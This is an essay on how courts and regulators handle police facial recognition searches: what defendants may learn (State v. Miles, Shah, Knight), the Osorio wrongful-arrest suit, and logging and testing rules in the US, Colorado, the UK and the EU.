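In *State v. Tybear Miles* (June 2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court decided that judges should not apply the Arteaga list automatically. Police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2021 had shown CCTV footage to an informant, who knew one of the men in it as "Fat Daddy" and gave them his Instagram name. An officer ran a facial recognition search with the man's Instagram photograph and reported "a positive match" for Tybear Miles.

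The results that prosecutors later disclosed were less clear. According to Lerer, NEC's software ranked Miles eighth out of ten. Rank One's software returned five different photographs of him, along with five other people. The court noted that his five photographs took the first five places. That is a much stronger sign of a match than eighth place, because a stranger who resembles the probe in one picture may not do so in four others. But the defence didn't know which versions police had used or whether both products had searched the same gallery. Prosecutors asked the State Police, who had no record of the search.

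In Signorelli's *Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey* (2025), prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because the informant had also given them the man's address and his girlfriend's car, so they would have found Miles anyway. His sister and his former girlfriend had also recognised him in other footage. They probably identified him correctly, since people recognise familiar faces well. But none of them saw the shooting, and no camera filmed it.

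The court unanimously ordered prosecutors to identify the software, its maker and version, the database and the operator. They must also hand over the software's published error rates, the original probe image, any edited copies and the photographs that matched. The judges expected this basic information to be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases.

They reversed the order to disclose the source code, at least for now. Under a test from an earlier New Jersey case about DNA software, prosecutors must first show that information is proprietary, and the defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers whether an expert supports the request, how specific it is, and whether a protective order, which limits who may see the material, would safeguard the company's secrets. Miles's lawyer told the court he didn't know how helpful the code would be.

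Withholding the source code does a defendant little harm if an expert can run the software. The court didn't mention a working copy in its ruling, so a vendor could argue that the copy is proprietary too. But an expert can run a program without seeing its source code, as NIST does when it tests vendors' algorithms, and a protective order could stop the expert from sharing the copy.

The ruling also doesn't settle what happens when the records no longer exist, because the court left the remedy to the trial judge. Signorelli had complained that neither judges nor lawyers knew what that remedy should be. Arteaga's case shows why the remedy matters, because police have little reason to keep a record if prosecutors face no penalty for failing to produce it.

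### Why a lead escapes scrutiny

When prosecutors present scientific evidence at trial, the defence can ask the judge for a hearing on whether the method is reliable. Mealey's *Hearing On Admissibility Of Fingerprint Evidence Ordered By N.J. Supreme Court* (2026) reported that the same court ordered such a hearing on the fingerprint evidence in a burglary case five days after the Miles ruling. Prosecutors had shown that evidence to a jury, but they seldom do so with a face match. Instead, the detective takes the match to a witness, the witness picks the suspect, and the jury hears only from the witness.

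Some judges see no need to examine the facial recognition search that led to a witness's identification. In *People v. Shah* (2025), a case Signorelli cites, a New York court refused to order disclosure because police had used the search as an investigative tool and the victim had picked the defendant from a photo line-up. In *People v. Knight* (2020), another New York court found that prosecutors had disclosed enough by providing the first 13 candidates, the only ones the detective had looked at and kept.

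The Knight decision is better reasoned than Shah. The judge in Knight found that police had identified the defendant independently of the search and had shown none of the images to a witness. The victim's choice in Shah is a much weaker reason to ignore the search, because a witness may well pick an innocent lookalike whom the software returned.

A defendant can't ask for records of a search he doesn't know about. Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops* cites a Washington Post investigation that found American police had obscured their use of the technology from defendants. Even defendants who know about the search may need the records to show a judge that the records matter. Those who plead guilty usually give up the chance to learn what the records contain.

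### The Osorio ruling

Wrongly arrested people can also sue, and a federal judge in Kentucky allowed one such case to proceed in November 2026. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He alleges that Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, relied solely on a face match. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

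ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused for now to grant the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law.

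Judges generally assume at this stage of a lawsuit that the plaintiff's account is true, so the decision is not a finding that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns arrests, not what a defendant may see before trial.

It could still affect record-keeping. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got an arrest warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Detectives who fear being sued may start describing the search in their warrant applications, and defence lawyers who read them would then know what to ask for. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

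### What the rules require

Courts deal with one case at a time, usually after something has gone wrong. Rules on testing and logging could ensure that the records exist before anyone asks for them.

| Rule | Testing | Records of searches | Does an update require a new test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal recommendations, 2024 (voluntary) | Before deployment and regularly afterwards, "whenever possible" | Detailed logs, kept for a "reasonable" time | Not specifically |
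| Colorado law | In operational conditions before deployment | Enough to allow audits | Not specifically |
| UK data protection regulator's audits, 2026 | Routine tests for bias | Clear records of the personal data used | Not specifically |
| Planned UK law | Independent tests for bias | Not yet decided | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Assessment before sale or use, with declared accuracy | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Yes, after a "substantial modification" |

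The American recommendations come closest to describing a full record. DHS, DOJ and OSTP advise police to log the time of each search, the user, the inputs and outputs, the search settings and the quality of the probe. Their list doesn't mention the software version or the state of the gallery, so a police force could follow it exactly and still be unable to repeat a search. They recommend that vendors supply test results for the version an agency buys, not for an earlier or adjusted one. They also recommend that agencies retrain users after a significant update, but they don't recommend retesting the software. The Justice Department now labels the document archived content.

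Colorado's law requires agencies to publish an accountability report before they use the technology and to tell defendants before trial if police used it on them. The sheriff's office in Arapahoe County named the exact version of its software, Rank One's ROC SDK 2.2.1, in a draft report, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition back in crime-fighting toolkit for Colorado police*. Miles's lawyers could not learn that much. But the draft also describes the software's score as indicating the likelihood of a match, which a similarity score does not do, so an agency can name its software version and still misunderstand the output.

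The sheriff's office stopped using the software when its supplier, LexisNexis, discontinued the service. An expert who wanted to repeat one of the office's earlier searches would know which version to ask for, but would need Rank One or LexisNexis to have kept a copy.

Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. The forces need to keep clearer records of what personal information they use and where it comes from, and to check that their systems are accurate. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that all forces should routinely test for bias, including bias from who is on a watchlist. Routine testing would catch some effects of an update,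 but a force that tests every January could use an updated system for most of a year before testing it.

The planned British law could close that gap. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises an oversight body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases, the body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology, according to the Home Office's announcement. The government says police technologies must undergo independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, but it does not say whether a new version needs a new test. It could settle this in the statutory code of practice it plans to write with the new regulator. The existing biometrics commissioner supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight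 Details* (2026).

Of these rules, only the EU's AI Act can require a new assessment when the software changes. It classes most police face search systems as high-risk. Vendors must assess these systems before selling them, declare their accuracy, and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". That term excludes changes planned for in the original assessment, so a vendor that describes future updates in advance may be able to avoid a new assessment.

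For face searches, the Act also requires automatic logs that record when someone used the system, which database it searched, which probes led to a match, and who verified the result. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though countries can exempt the police from this. The logs needn't include the candidates or their scores, and they need only be kept for six months, which is short for a criminal case. Miles's lawyers, for example, asked in June 2024 for details of a search police ran in June 2021.

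These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment delayed them to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as face searches.

### Objections from police and vendors

In Disler and Reilly's *Brief of Amicus Curiae New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police* (2025), the chiefs argued that wide disclosure would overburden police. They said small forces may lack the staff to answer long technical requests, and may not own or even possess the information because another agency or a company holds it. The chiefs wanted courts to order disclosure of proprietary information only when a defendant shows an intolerable risk that the search led a witness to identify the wrong person.

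Reconstructing a search years later is a burden for an officer, but most of that work disappears if the software saves the record automatically. Suppose each record takes up five megabytes, enough for the probe, its edited version, 20 small photographs and the settings. The roughly 291,000 searches that British police ran in the year to March 2026 would need about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A daily list of which of the 19 million photographs were in the gallery would add about 55 gigabytes a year. Agencies could require this logging in the contract, so that a small force wouldn't have to build anything.

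Signorelli objects that a fixed list becomes outdated as technology changes, which is a fair criticism of the Arteaga list. The Supreme Court's approach largely avoids this problem because the Court looks at which tools police used and how they used them, whatever the technology.

Vendors worry that disclosure would help competitors. New Jersey Monitor reported that some require police to sign non-disclosure agreements. A force bound by one may be unable to answer a defendant's questions without breaching it. But most of what an expert needs isn't secret, since a rival could learn almost nothing about how to build the software from a version number, a threshold and a list of scores. The working copy is more sensitive, so a vendor could deposit each version with an independent laboratory that runs searches for both sides. The laboratory could also keep running them if the vendor discontinued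 the product or went out of business.

The hardest objection to keeping candidate lists is that most of the people on them had nothing to do with the crime. If British police kept 20 candidate photographs for every search that returned a possible match, they could store more than four million pictures a year. Some would be custody photographs that police should have deleted, and the ICO's auditors have told forces not to keep images for longer than necessary.

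Police could keep the photographs only for searches that produced a lead. If about 2% of searches did so, as in Scotland, police would keep roughly 120,000 pictures a year. They could hold these in the case files until any appeals were over. For all other searches, they could keep the probe, the settings, the scores and the candidates' reference numbers. Those records matter too, because a search that failed to find a defendant who was in the gallery may be evidence in his favour.

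Defendants would still see strangers' faces, and sometimes learn their names, because a lawyer can't investigate an alternative suspect without knowing who he is. A judge can restrict this information to the defence lawyers and their expert, and can release a name only when there is some reason to think the person was involved.
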